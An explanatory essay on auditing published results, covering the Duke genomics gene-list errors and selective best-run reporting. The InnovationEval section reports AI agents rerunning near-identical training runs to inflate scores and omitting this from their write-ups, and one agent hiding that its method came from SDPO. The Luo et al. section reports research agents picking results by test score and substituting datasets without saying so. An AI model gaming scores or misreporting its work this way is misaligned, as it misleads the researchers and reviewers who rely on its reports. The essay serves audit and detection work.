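About 70% of patients with ovarian cancer respond to the standard first treatment, and a test that identified them in advance would be very useful. In 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University claimed they could predict a patient's response to a drug from the activity of genes in the tumour. They used *microarrays*, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Their training data came from the NCI60, a panel of human tumour cells grown in laboratories. Public records show how strongly each chemotherapy drug slows the growth of each *cell line* in the panel.

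For each drug, the Duke group picked the most sensitive and the most resistant cell lines. Its software then selected the genes whose activity differed most between the two sets and used them to build a model that classified patients' tumours. The group published a list of the selected genes for each of seven drugs, as well as heatmaps, coloured grids that show how active each gene is in each cell line. In 2007, Hsu and colleagues, including Potti and Nevins, added two more drugs, cisplatin and pemetrexed.

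Each entry in a gene list is a *probeset*, a group of probes on the chip that measures one gene. Several probesets can measure the same gene.

### One row out of place

Coombes, Wang and Baggerly (2007) started with the Duke group's stated method and reported in *Microarrays* that they couldn't reproduce the group's selection of cell lines. But the group had given them its software and the cell lines it used for the first seven drugs, so they could still check the later steps.

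*Using the Duke Software* (Coombes, Wang and Baggerly, 2007) reports that the software reproduced the published heatmap exactly for six of the seven drugs, but that the gene lists hardly matched. Five of the seven lists had no probesets in common with the software's output. Topotecan's list shared seven out of 150, and etoposide's shared three out of 50.

Sorting the two lists for one drug and putting them side by side showed that the Duke group had printed 1881_at where the software had selected 1882_g_at, and 31321_at where it had selected 31322_at. Each printed name belonged to the row just above the right one in the chip's table.

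Coombes and colleagues traced this to how the software reads its files. It takes activity measurements from one file and probeset names from another, which must not have a heading. If it has one, every name moves down one row, so each probeset gets the name of the one before it.

The table shows how many entries match after correcting for this shift. The counts for cisplatin and pemetrexed are from the 2009 paper, and the others are from the 2007 report.

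| Drug | Entries in the published list | Matched after the shift | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorouracil | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Topotecan | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Etoposide | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Pemetrexed | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Doxorubicin | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Cisplatin | 45 | 41 | 4 |
| Paclitaxel | 35 | 28 | 7 |
| Docetaxel | 50 | 31 | 19 |
| Cyclophosphamide | 35 | 0 | 35 |

With cyclophosphamide excluded, the shift recovers 505 of 540 entries, or 94%. It also explains why seven topotecan entries matched without it. In each case, the software had selected two neighbouring rows, so the wrong name listed for one was the correct name for the other.

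Cyclophosphamide remained a failure. Baggerly and Coombes later pointed out that the body has to convert this drug into its active form, so it has no direct effect on cell lines. No choice of sensitive and resistant lines could have been meaningful.

### Searching for the cell lines

Cisplatin was harder, because Hsu and colleagues hadn't named the cell lines. They had taken the lines from another group's panel of 30, and their heatmap showed nine resistant lines and six sensitive ones.

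Baggerly and Coombes first plotted the activity of the published genes in all 30 lines and saw no pattern. When they moved every gene down one row, two groups of lines stood out. This gave them a first guess of ten resistant lines and seven sensitive ones, and the software reproduced 30 of the 45 entries from it. A program then changed one line at a time to resistant, sensitive or unused, and kept whichever change produced the most matches. Dropping one line raised the count to 36, dropping a second raised it to 41, and no further change improved it.

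This is a large search by trial, since each of the 30 lines can have three states, giving 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, possible choices. But a list of 45 entries from a chip with 22,215 probesets contains far more information than a table cell. By the same kind of bound as for the constructed table, the probability that any of those choices would match 41 entries of a random list is below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

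The program had looked only for matching names, so the published heatmap provided a separate check. The lines the program chose also reproduced the heatmap exactly.

In November 2009, the Duke group posted new data for both drugs. Baggerly (2009), in *Exploring Data Posted for Cisplatin and Pemetrexed*, found that the corrected pemetrexed list had the same 85 entries as the auditors' reconstruction. The group labeled one cell line ACHN where the auditors had inferred TK-10, but the numbers in that column were TK-10's, so the auditors had identified the line correctly without seeing the file.

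The new cisplatin list agreed less well with the reconstruction, sharing only 24 of 45 entries, partly because the group now named one different cell line. But the Duke software, run on the newly posted data, reproduced only 31 of the 45, so 14 entries were still unexplained.

### Why dozens of matches outweigh one

For fluorouracil, one shift matched all 45 entries. A match on a single gene would have meant nothing. The chip used for fluorouracil has 12,558 probesets, not counting controls, so two unrelated lists of 45 would share 45 × 45 / 12,558 = 0.16 entries on average. An auditor who tried shifts of up to ten rows in either direction would expect about three accidental matches in total. Explaining the 72.5 in the constructed table by the best three seeds carries the same risk of an accidental match.

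The other drugs add to the evidence because fluorouracil has already fixed the size and direction of the shift, so it can't be adjusted to fit topotecan's 150 entries. This is the table-wide rule applied to gene lists instead of table cells. The cisplatin list needed the same shift, although it came from a different chip and a different panel of cell lines.

A single names file with a heading could have shifted all the lists from the first chip, so the repeated matches don't show that anyone made the mistake many times.

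The mistake also has a known cause and no obvious benefit. Someone who wanted to invent a convincing list would choose genes known to matter in cancer, not the names one row above the right ones. Potti and Nevins accepted that the lists had been off by one, and said they had corrected the lists, in a reply printed beside the 2007 letter by Coombes and colleagues.

### The genes that no run produced

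After the shift, four drugs still had a few entries that the software didn't select:

- Cisplatin: ERCC1 (two probesets), ERCC4 and FANCM.
- Doxorubicin: ERCC4, BCL2 (three probesets) and CDKN1B.
- Paclitaxel: ERCC1 (two probesets), ERCC4, ERBB2, BCL2L11, K-ALPHA-1 and MAPT.
- Docetaxel: ERCC1, ERCC4, ERBB2, BCL2L11, K-ALPHA-1 and 14 others.

Hsu and colleagues had singled out the four cisplatin entries as interesting. Cancer cells can resist cisplatin by repairing the damage it does to their DNA, and ERCC1 and ERCC4 are repair genes. Finding them among the selected genes made the method look biologically plausible.

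Two of the four, one of the ERCC1 probesets and the one for FANCM, weren't measured at all. The manufacturer sold the set as two chips, U133A and U133B. These two probesets are on U133B, and the group that supplied the data had used only U133A, so no software could have selected them from that data.

The other two genes aren't in the published heatmap either. The software reproduced the heatmap exactly with its own 45 probesets, which include none of the four leftover genes. The paper's heatmap and gene list therefore describe different sets of genes.

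The leftover genes also don't show the one-row shift. If the software had selected ERCC1, the faulty names file would have replaced its name with the name one row above. The correct names suggest that these genes were added to the lists after the software had run.

There is a clue to that route for 14 of the docetaxel leftovers, which appear together, unshifted, as entries 7 to 20 in a table by Chang and colleagues. The table lists the 92 genes that best separated patients who responded to docetaxel from those who didn't, and the Duke group had tested its docetaxel predictor on those same patients. Coombes and colleagues suspected that someone had included the genes by mistake, and warned that the test might be easier if the model used them.

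Potti and Nevins denied this. They acknowledged further errors in assembling the lists but argued that the predictions depended on the training data, not on the printed lists. They may be right, but that doesn't support the biological argument for cisplatin. If the model never used the four leftover genes, their role in DNA repair is no evidence that the model makes sense.

Baggerly and Coombes concluded that the lists included genes from other sources, even other chips, and that poor documentation had hidden this. They didn't claim to know how the genes got there.

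### What an exception would have cost

An auditor who wanted the cisplatin list to pass could have argued that the authors might have added a few genes from earlier literature, since researchers often know which genes matter for a drug. Accepting that explanation would raise the count from 41 to 45, and the audit would report a complete match. Readers would then take the DNA-repair genes as a confirmed result of the software, even though it had selected none of them.

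Such exceptions explain nothing, because each one only repeats the entry it is supposed to explain. Picking one probeset out of 22,215 takes 14.4 bits, and matching one entry gives back no more than that. Picking the row shift from the 20 candidates above takes 4.3 bits, and the shift explains 505 entries. (An exception that the authors state in the paper is another matter, since the auditor doesn't have to choose it.)

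A pass mark of 90% would have done the same damage as an exception, because the cisplatin list scores 91% and the doxorubicin list 94%. A percentage gives every entry equal weight, but the authors based their biological argument on the few that failed. An auditor should therefore list the leftover genes by name and check what the paper says about each.

Some remainders are less serious, such as the unexplained 2.8% in Reinhart and Rogoff's appendix table, which could come from a blank cell. The leftover genes are harder to dismiss because the same ones recur across drugs, the paper discusses several of them in its text, and two were never measured.

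A checker could also be too generous about the Duke group's predictions for drug combinations. The 2006 paper predicted responses to TFAC, a combination of four drugs. A 2007 study by Bonnefoi and colleagues claimed to validate the approach on two other combinations, TET and FEC. Baggerly and Coombes used spreadsheet formulas and the scores to work out how the group had combined the probabilities for single drugs. For TFAC, the group added the four probabilities and subtracted their product. For TET, which consists of two drugs, it took the larger probability. For FEC, it multiplied the sum of the three probabilities by ⅝ and subtracted ¼.

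If each individual drug has a probability of 0.5, the rules give 1.94, 0.5 and 0.69. The first is above 1, so it isn't a probability, and the group rescaled the scores from that rule to run from 0 to 1. Baggerly and Coombes reported that none of the rules was standard and that it wasn't clear which of the three the second study had validated. An auditor who allowed each combination its own rule could instead have recorded three successful reconstructions.

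### What later inquiries added

All 85 pemetrexed entries matched, leaving no genes over, but the public drug data showed that the Duke group had swapped the labels for sensitive and resistant cell lines. If the method had worked, it would have steered patients towards the wrong drug. When Baggerly and Coombes repeated the general approach without the errors, the predictions were no better than chance.

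Baggerly (2026), in *Rigor and Reproducibility*, recalls that they learned in June 2009 that clinical trials based on these predictions were under way. Duke suspended the trials that autumn. In November, Baggerly reported to Duke and the National Cancer Institute that either the sample labels or the gene labels were wrong throughout the newly posted data for testing the predictors. The review Duke had commissioned didn't mention his report, and in January 2010 Duke announced that the results strengthened its confidence in the approach. Duke suspended the trials again in July and ended them in November 2010, after 117 patients had enrolled.

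The retractions that followed were for a different reason. *Retraction* (Salter, Acharya and colleagues, 2011) explains that the 2006 team had found wrong labels for patients' responses in some of the test data. With the right labels, two of the published predictors failed.

The reconstruction proved that the printed lists were shifted, that the leftover genes didn't come from the software, and that two of them couldn't have come from the chip. It couldn't show who had added the leftover genes or why. In their 2007 letter, Coombes and colleagues wrote that they didn't believe any of the errors were intentional.

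The US Office of Research Integrity found misconduct eight years later. It relied on Duke's investigations and its own further analysis, according to the Federal Register's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015). The Duke Chronicle's *New Office of Research Integrity report clear* (2015) reported the office's finding that Potti had falsified data sets behind the trials. Grens, in *Oncologist Found Guilty of Misconduct*, writes that the misconduct involved six grant applications and nine publications, all since retracted. Potti admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement, according to The Cancer Letter's *ORI’s Deal with Potti Doesn’t Address The Role Duke Deans Played* (2015). Falsifying data sets is different from adding four names to a gene list, so the finding doesn't prove that someone added those names to deceive.

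## Selective reporting that one rule explains

The auditors could question the leftover genes in the cisplatin list, but a single rule may explain every number in a table of selected results. Suppose the imaginary paper had printed 73.1 for dataset A, 64.9 for B and 81.0 for C. Taking the best of the five seeds on each dataset reproduces all three. Even if the auditor had tried all 61 conventions that choose runs by name or by rank, an invented table would match one of them at most 0.5% of the time, so someone almost certainly computed these numbers. They would still mislead a reader who took them for typical results or compared them with another method's average.

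### How much the best run gains by luck

Suppose that the scores of independent runs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Write Φ(x) for the probability that one run scores less than x standard deviations above the mean. The best of n runs falls below x only if all of them do, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ. For five runs, this probability is one half when Φ(x) is 0.87, or x = 1.13. The average is slightly higher than this midpoint. It is

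∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. The table gives the result for several values of n, and converts it into points for runs with a standard deviation of 1.1, as on dataset A.

| Runs | Average lead of the best run over the mean | In points | Chance of beating one run of an equally good baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 0.6 | 67% |
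| 5 | 1.16 | 1.3 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.7 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.1 | 95% |

The last column doesn't depend on the bell curve. If eleven runs are equally good, each is equally likely to score highest, so the best of ten beats the eleventh with probability 10/11. Dataset A happens to fit the formula closely, since its best seed is 1.3 points above its mean.

Choosing the best run separately on each dataset raises the reported average more than choosing one run for the whole table. All the scores together average 71.9. Seed d, the best single run overall, averages 72.6, while the best scores on each of the three datasets average 73.0. No single model averaged 73.0, because those three scores came from seeds d, b and c.

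An auditor who repeated the experiment with the same rule wouldn't expose the selection. The best of five new runs would again average about 73.1. Its standard deviation would be about 0.7 points, compared with 1.1 for a single run, so the inflated result would look stable.

### Near-identical runs in InnovationEval

InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI, tests whether an AI agent can discover a machine-learning technique on its own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gives early results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had to invent a method of *post-training*, the further training of a language model after it has learned from a large body of text, and to beat a strong existing baseline. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. The test compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO),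 a technique recently published by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

Both agents struggled to make progress and began repeating nearly identical training runs. They then submitted the best result for each dataset, according to the summary by Alfaqeeh and colleagues. The transcripts show that both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some metrics. Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns.

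Fable 5 claimed an improvement, but Owen and Bye concluded that its technique made no difference to performance. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. Sol's method also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and counted only the part of the method within the scope of the task. Selection accounts for an unknown part of this drop, which combines both corrections. Even the 15% seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol could read and copy.

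Reporting only the best run can make luck look like partial success. Suppose a real innovation would add five points, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. An agent with a useless method could report the best of five runs and appear, on average, to have achieved 26% of that gain, or 34% with ten runs.

A run with several checkpoints offers several chances of a high score. Scores from the same run tend to rise and fall together, so an extra checkpoint raises the expected best score less than an extra run would. If ten scores have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the best of them is on average 1.09 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 if they were independent. The inflation is therefore larger than an auditor would estimate by counting only runs, but smaller than they would estimate by counting every checkpoint as an independent try.

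Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without doing the intended task. They leave open how far the agents were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently. An auditor can exclude the gain without settling this, because rerunning a method doesn't produce a new one, whatever the reason for the rerun.

### Choosing a result after seeing its test score

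In InnovationEval, the agents' reasons for repeating their runs were in the transcripts. When no reason is recorded, an experiment can still show whether test scores influence a system's choice. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, ran such an experiment on two open-source systems that do research and write papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They used each system's default language models, except that OpenAI's o3-mini replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing code in The AI Scientist v2. These are 2025 systems, so the percentages below may not hold for agents built on newer models.

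The task was to learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. Luo and colleagues invented the task so that it could not have been in any model's training data. They collected 20 research projects from each system. From each project's log they took five candidate results that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. In a second version, they reversed the order of only the test scores, so that the best candidate in training and validation now had the worst test score.

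They then ran each system's selection step ten times per project for each version to choose the candidate to report. A selector that did not use the test scores should choose each candidate about as often in one version as in the other.

| Rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
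| 1 | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the highest test score in 49% of trials. It chose the third candidate, the only one whose test score stays the same when the order is reversed, in 3.5%. There could be an innocent reason to avoid a candidate that does well in validation and badly on the test, since it may have a bug, but a careful researcher with that concern would favour the third candidate.

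The evidence against Agent Laboratory is weaker because it still most often chose the candidate that did best in training and validation, so test scores seem to have been one influence among several. For both systems, the 200 trials in each condition come from only 20 projects, so they are less independent than the reported significance tests assume. The AI Scientist's shift from 0% to 49% is too large for this to matter much. The experiment doesn't measure how many points the selection added to published scores.

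In another test, Luo and colleagues offered the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. When the task description listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure on the test data in all 20 runs. In ten of those runs, the researchers had added errors to the test labels to make the shape measure the less flattering of the two. The logs showed that the system chose the measure while planning, before it had any results. The report was still incomplete, but leaving out the colour measure couldn't have been a response to the scores. An auditor who finds that a paper left something out should therefore check when that choice was made.

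### What the logs add

Luo and colleagues also measured how well a language model, a May 2025 preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect such problems. They tested it on 200 projects, half of which involved selection on test results. They first gave it only each project's paper, and then the paper with the logs and code.

| Evidence | Flagged among 100 selective projects | Flagged among 100 others | Accuracy |
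|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 32 | 25 | 53.5% |
| Paper, logs and code | 67 | 27 | 70.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did little better than chance. When it also had the logs and code, it caught twice as many projects with selective reporting and raised barely more false alarms. Averaged over all four kinds of problem in the study, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 74.0%. That average is less informative about real papers, because Luo and colleagues had to insert some of the other problems by hand.

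A flag from the better-informed auditor is still weak evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 67/27, or about 2.5 to 1, while a flag based on the paper alone has a ratio of 1.3 to 1. If one paper in five were selective, only 38% of the papers flagged by the better-informed auditor would be selective. A newer model might do better.

Luo and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four kinds of problem, using Fisher's exact test of whether the two accuracies are equal. But for selection on test results, the printed accuracies mean 107 and 140 correct answers out of 200, which give a p-value of about 0.001. The improvement remains convincing, but the reported p-value doesn't follow from the reported accuracies.

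Human reviewers who see only the paper can suspect selective reporting but have trouble confirming it. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a 2026 experiment in which experts reviewed papers by agents. One reviewer wrote that the results seemed to come from "post hoc choices", meaning choices made after seeing the outcome. Such a suspicion is a good reason to ask for the logs.

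An auditor with complete logs can do part of the check by counting. Runs whose configurations differ only in the seed are repeats, so the auditor can rank the reported score among them. If someone had picked one of five seeds for each of the three datasets without looking at the scores, the chance of picking the best one every time would be 1/5³, or 0.8%. The auditor could therefore be fairly sure, without reading any transcript, that someone selected the scores in the version of the table that reports 73.1, 64.9 and 81.0.

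The count fails if the authors or their agent deleted the losing runs. Total processor time is a useful check because the computing provider usually keeps a record of it. If the logged runs account for 600 hours and the project used 3,000, the auditor should ask about the other 2,400. Failed runs and debugging may explain the difference, but so may many discarded results.

### Computed, disclosed and fair

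An auditor should ask separately whether someone computed the number, whether the paper discloses how, and whether the comparison is fair, since almost any combination of answers is possible. Checking the number against the logs answers the first question. The second requires reading the paper, and the third requires knowing how many tries the other methods had.

| Case | Computed | Disclosed | Fair comparison |
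|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in InnovationEval | Yes | No | No |
| Fable 5 in InnovationEval | Yes | In part | No |
| Best of ten against one baseline run, with both stated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Best of five for every method, not stated | Yes | No | Possibly |

Owen and Bye write that the agents' write-ups weren't directly untrue, which is why the first two rows have "yes" under "computed". If the auditor's only verdict were "consistent with the logs", both write-ups could pass. If the only alternative were "fabricated", an auditor who noticed the reruns would accuse the agents of inventing numbers that their experiments had produced. (A single seed reported as a mean over three is different again, because there the paper makes a false statement about the computation.)

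Adding the words "best of ten runs" discloses how the number was computed but leaves the comparison unfair. To make it fair, the authors would have to give the baseline ten runs as well or report the mean for both.

Luo and colleagues found another example when they tested whether the systems trained on test data. They secretly changed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly could score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 nevertheless reported an accuracy of 100% in three of 20 runs and 97.48% in a fourth. It had replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or with data it had generated, rather than training on the test data, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. A program could trace such a score to the system's own output, so an auditor who checked only whether the score had been computed would miss that comparing it with a reference score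 of 70% or 80% on the full dataset is meaningless.

A correct number from a fair comparison can still support a false claim about its cause. Owen and Bye also tested GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. It got the highest score by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the code for that name. Recalculating its scores would not reveal where the method came from.

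### When best-of-several reporting is defensible

Authors who report their best run may defend this as standard practice in their field, which is reasonable if every method had the same number of tries and the paper states the rule. A benchmark that Epoch AI built on the card game Earthborne Rangers nearly meets these conditions. Its main score is the better of a model's last two playthroughs. The rule is the same for every model, and the instructions tell the agent in advance that only those two count and that it can use the earlier ones to explore.

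Taking the better of two scores raises every model's result by 0.56 standard deviations on average. Epoch AI samples this score five times for newer models and ten times for some older ones. More samples make an average more precise without raising it. If the published score were the highest of all the samples, the older models sampled ten times would have an advantage.

Equal numbers of tries don't guarantee a fair comparison of average quality. Suppose two methods have the same mean, but one varies by 1.1 points and the other by 0.5. Reporting the best of five runs adds 1.3 points to the first method's score and 0.6 to the second's, so the less reliable method appears to win by 0.7. Discarded versions of a method also count as tries. Authors who tuned their own system fifty times and ran the baseline with its default settings haven't given both the same chance, even if the final table reports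 five seeds for each.

How the reader will use the result also matters. Someone who plans to train several models and use the best one may reasonably want to know how good the best is. The authors should then choose it by validation score and measure it once on the test data. If they choose it by test score, some of its lead is luck that won't carry over to new data. For example, if half the variance between runs comes from real differences between the models and half from noise in the test, the best of five on dataset A would see its 1.3-point test lead shrink to about 0.6 on new data.

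None of this excuses the agents in InnovationEval, because neither write-up properly disclosed the reruns. Common practice doesn't justify that omission, since stating the rule takes only a few words. A stated rule also lets readers make a rough correction. If a paper reports 73.1 as the best of five runs with a standard deviation of 1.1, readers can subtract 1.3 to get 71.8, which is exactly the mean for dataset A.

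## An audit of one table, step by step

An auditor can combine the methods from these cases into one procedure. Each step addresses a failure in at least one of the cases, but the procedure isn't an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Record the convention that the text, code and configuration files give, with the source of each choice.
2. Write a finite candidate list, and log every attempt.
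3. Test the stated convention on every cell.
4. Test each alternative on the whole table.
5. Check the result on held-out cells and on altered tables.
6. Give each block of the table a verdict.
7. Ask the authors about whatever is left.

### Recording the convention first

The auditor starts with a copy of the paper with the results removed. Suppose the imaginary paper's methods text reads "mean ± standard deviation over five seeds", and its files determine most of the other choices.

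| Choice | Rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | All five | Text, configuration |
| Failed runs | None failed | Logs |
| Checkpoint | Last | Configuration |
| Data split | Test | Evaluation script |
| Weighting | Equal for every item | Evaluation script |
| Order | Score each run, then average | Text |
| Spread | Standard deviation, formula not given | Text |
| Rounding | Not given | None |

The authors may have used the sample or the population formula (the Python libraries NumPy and pandas have different defaults), and they may have rounded to the nearest decimal or dropped the extra digits. The stated convention therefore has four readings, and the auditor counts all four.

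Many real papers would leave more rows empty. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on language models and found only four that mention more than one training run or give a spread. None of the 26 reports from 2024 onward does. Türkoğlu asks authors who ran a model once to say so, which would at least fill in the row for seeds.

### Ten candidates and a log

Next, the auditor lists the alternatives. The ten ordinary conventions counted earlier are enough, and each must apply to all three rows. The auditor sends the list to a colleague before uncovering the results, so that nobody can add to it unnoticed.

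The log keeps the failures as well as the successes. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, propose something similar for training runs. Researchers may experiment freely, but once they submit a run for checking, a public ledger keeps its full specification and the verdict, even if the run fails. For the constructed table, the log looks like this:

| Convention | A | B | C | Rows matched |
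|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Printed in the paper* | *72.5* | *63.7* | *80.1* | |
| Mean of all five (stated) | 71.8 | 63.7 | 80.1 | B, C |
| Median | 71.5 | 63.6 | 80.3 | None |
| Best run | 73.1 | 64.9 | 81.0 | None |
| Mean of the best three | 72.5 | 64.2 | 80.6 | A |
| Mean without the worst | 72.2 | 64.0 | 80.4 | None |
| Mean without the best | 71.5 | 63.4 | 79.9 | None |
| Mean without the best and worst | 71.8 | 63.6 | 80.1 | C |
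| First seed | 71.2 | 63.1 | 80.3 | None |
| Last seed | 71.5 | 63.6 | 79.5 | None |
| Mean of the first three | 71.5 | 63.6 | 80.1 | C |

The stated convention fits rows B and C but gives 71.8 for row A instead of 72.5. No alternative fits more than one row, and the best three miss B and C by half a point each.

Of the four readings of the stated convention, only the sample formula with ordinary rounding gives the printed spread in every row. The printed spread for A is also evidence against the explanation that row A reports the best three seeds, which average 72.5 but have a spread of 0.9, not 1.1. No other subset of seeds averages 72.5, so no subset reproduces both numbers printed for A, and the row remains unexplained.

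### Predicting cells that played no part in the choice

An auditor who picks a convention because it fits some cells should test it on others. In a table with three rows, the auditor can choose the convention using one row, test it on the other two, and repeat this for each row.

| Row used to choose | Candidates that fit it | What they predict elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A | Best three | B 64.2, C 80.6 (both wrong) |
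| B | All five | A 71.8 (wrong), C 80.1 (right) |
| C | All five | A 71.8 (wrong), B 63.7 (right) |
| C | Without the best and worst | A 71.8, B 63.6 (both wrong) |
| C | First three | A 71.5, B 63.6 (both wrong) |

The only convention that fits B also predicts C. Since C has 20 plausible values, an invented value would match that prediction 1 time in 20. This chance doesn't depend on how many conventions the auditor tried on B, so held-out cells are especially useful when nobody knows how many were tried. If several conventions had fit B, each would have had its own chance of matching C by accident.

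The test works only if the auditor hasn't seen the held-out cells, so a colleague or a program should pick them at random and hide them. In a table with 30 cells, the auditor might choose a convention using ten, predict the other 20, and list the misses by name.

### Running the search on altered tables

The auditor also has to know how often the same search would accept a wrong table. Rows A, B and C have 28, 23 and 20 plausible values, so there are 12,880 possible tables, few enough for a program to try them all.

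Only ten of these match one of the ten candidates in every row. In the real table, the stated convention fits only two of the three rows. That convention fits at least two rows in 69 of the 12,880 tables (0.5%). If the auditor accepted two matching rows under any of the ten candidates, 590 tables (4.6%) would pass. So it's unlikely that someone invented the whole table and B and C match the stated mean by luck.

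The auditor should also alter A alone, because A is the cell in doubt. A could take 27 wrong values, and with B and C as printed, no candidate reproduces a table containing any of them. Five of the 27 would pass if each row could have its own candidate, and 18 would pass if A could use any subset of seeds. An auditor who adds a convention partway through therefore has to rerun the altered tables with the longer list.

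A larger table has too many variants to test them all, so the auditor samples a few hundred. Besides the kind of decoys described earlier, the sample should include tables with small changes in the authors' favour, because a person who cheated would probably make changes like these. If none of 300 tables with one kind of alteration passes, the true pass rate for that kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

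### Five verdicts

| Verdict | What the auditor found | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Fits as stated | The stated convention reproduces the block | Nothing |
| Documented | One undisclosed convention reproduces the block, and the authors' files show that they used it | The authors correct the text |
| Weak match | One undisclosed convention reproduces the block, but no file mentions it | The auditor asks for a file, and reports the length of the list and the pass rate of altered tables |
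| Unexplained | Different cells need different conventions | The auditor asks the authors |
| No match | No candidate reproduces the number | The auditor asks the authors |

A "block" is the whole table unless the authors mark parts of it as different. The auditor names any cell that breaks its block's pattern, as with the leftover genes in the cisplatin list. In this table, B and C fit as stated. A's mean is unexplained, and its mean and spread together have no match.

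"Documented" is worth only as much as the file behind it, and it doesn't mean that the comparison is fair.

Hicsonmez and colleagues, for example, propose a simpler scale. It includes a status for papers without logs, "unavailable", which auditors also need. But a reviewer could use its "inconclusive" status for two very different findings, a single convention that explains 30 cells and a different excuse in every cell.

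A scale that grades each number by how close it is to the original would miss the problem. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), on AI agents that reproduce social-science tables, gives a cell an A if the new value is within 2% of the original and a B if it is within 20%. The printed 72.5 is within 1% of 71.8, so every mean in the constructed table would get an A. That tolerance makes sense for an agent that has to rebuild an analysis from a description, but an auditor with the original logs can expect exact agreement.

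None of the five verdicts is "fabricated", just as Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't treat an uncertified number as false. Row A would look the same whether someone had mistyped the mean, a log was missing, or someone had raised the mean by 0.7 and left the spread unchanged.

### Writing to the authors

A query can be short:

> Your table gives 72.5 ± 1.1 for dataset A, and your methods section describes each entry as the mean and standard deviation over five seeds. The five logged scores for A are 71.2, 72.8, 70.4, 73.1 and 71.5, which give 71.8 ± 1.1. The same calculation reproduces your results for B and C. Could you tell us how you computed the mean for A, and send the script or log with its date? If you repeated a run, or if a run is missing from the logs, please include its record.

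The query doesn't mention the best three seeds, because an author who is unsure where the number came from, or an AI agent trying to close the matter, could agree to any explanation offered.

Before the reply arrives, the auditor can predict which score changed, supposing that the authors repeated one of the five runs and the paper used the new score. Replacing seed c's 70.4 with 73.7, 73.8 or 73.9 gives exactly 72.5 ± 1.1. No replacement for any of the other four seeds gives both numbers. Adding a sixth run wouldn't work either, because it would need to score about 76, which would raise the spread to about 2.

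The auditor does not tell the authors this. If the authors reply that seed c crashed and the new run scored 73.8, and they send a log from before the query, their explanation has passed a test it could easily have failed. If the auditor had asked whether a rerun of seed c scored about 73.8, a "yes" would have been very weak evidence.

The authors may instead find a typing error and send the script's output, which shows 71.8. They should then correct the table and check every claim that depends on it. If a baseline scored 72.0 on A, the paper's method now scores below it instead of above it. If the authors reply that they averaged the best three runs on A, this explains the mean but not the spread, and it contradicts their text. If they don't reply, the auditor publishes both figures and leaves the verdict at "unexplained".

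### Honest tables with more than one convention

Some honest tables can't pass a table-wide test because authors often copy the scores of rival methods from other papers. In Türkoğlu's sample, 22 of the 40 reports took some comparison scores from other reports, and only eight reran the other models under one setup. Language models coded the reports, and a program checked that their quotations were real, but no human has checked their readings yet. The habit is older than large language models. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), which examined 769 papers, found that copying was rare before 2015 but that nearly 40% of papers from 2019 and 2020 included copied scores, often without making clear whether the scores were comparable.

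The auditor should allow separate blocks only where the text or code marks them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training language models, shows how to mark them. Six columns of its main table are grey because other people measured those numbers, and an appendix lists the source of every cell. The appendix also gives the authors' order of preference among sources and includes a warning that the table doesn't compare the models under a common setup.

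If the imaginary paper had marked row A as copied, the auditor would look for 72.5 in the cited paper. The logs would be irrelevant to that row, and finding the number would show only that the authors had copied it correctly.

Each separate block makes it easier for an invented table to pass. With the ten candidates, the counts are these:

| Freedom allowed | Invented tables that pass, of 12,880 | Share |
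|---|---|---|
| One convention for all rows | 10 | 0.08% |
| A separate one for A, which the paper marks as different | 54 | 0.4% |
| A separate one for any single row, which the auditor picks | 144 | 1.1% |
| A separate one for every row | 294 | 2.3% |

These shares look small because they apply to the case where all three rows are invented. If only A is invented, allowing it a separate convention raises its chance of passing from 1 in 28 to 6 in 28, even if the paper marks the row. The authors should therefore state each block's convention as well as its boundary, so that the auditor tests a single rule for that block instead of searching for one that fits.

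### When the logs are false

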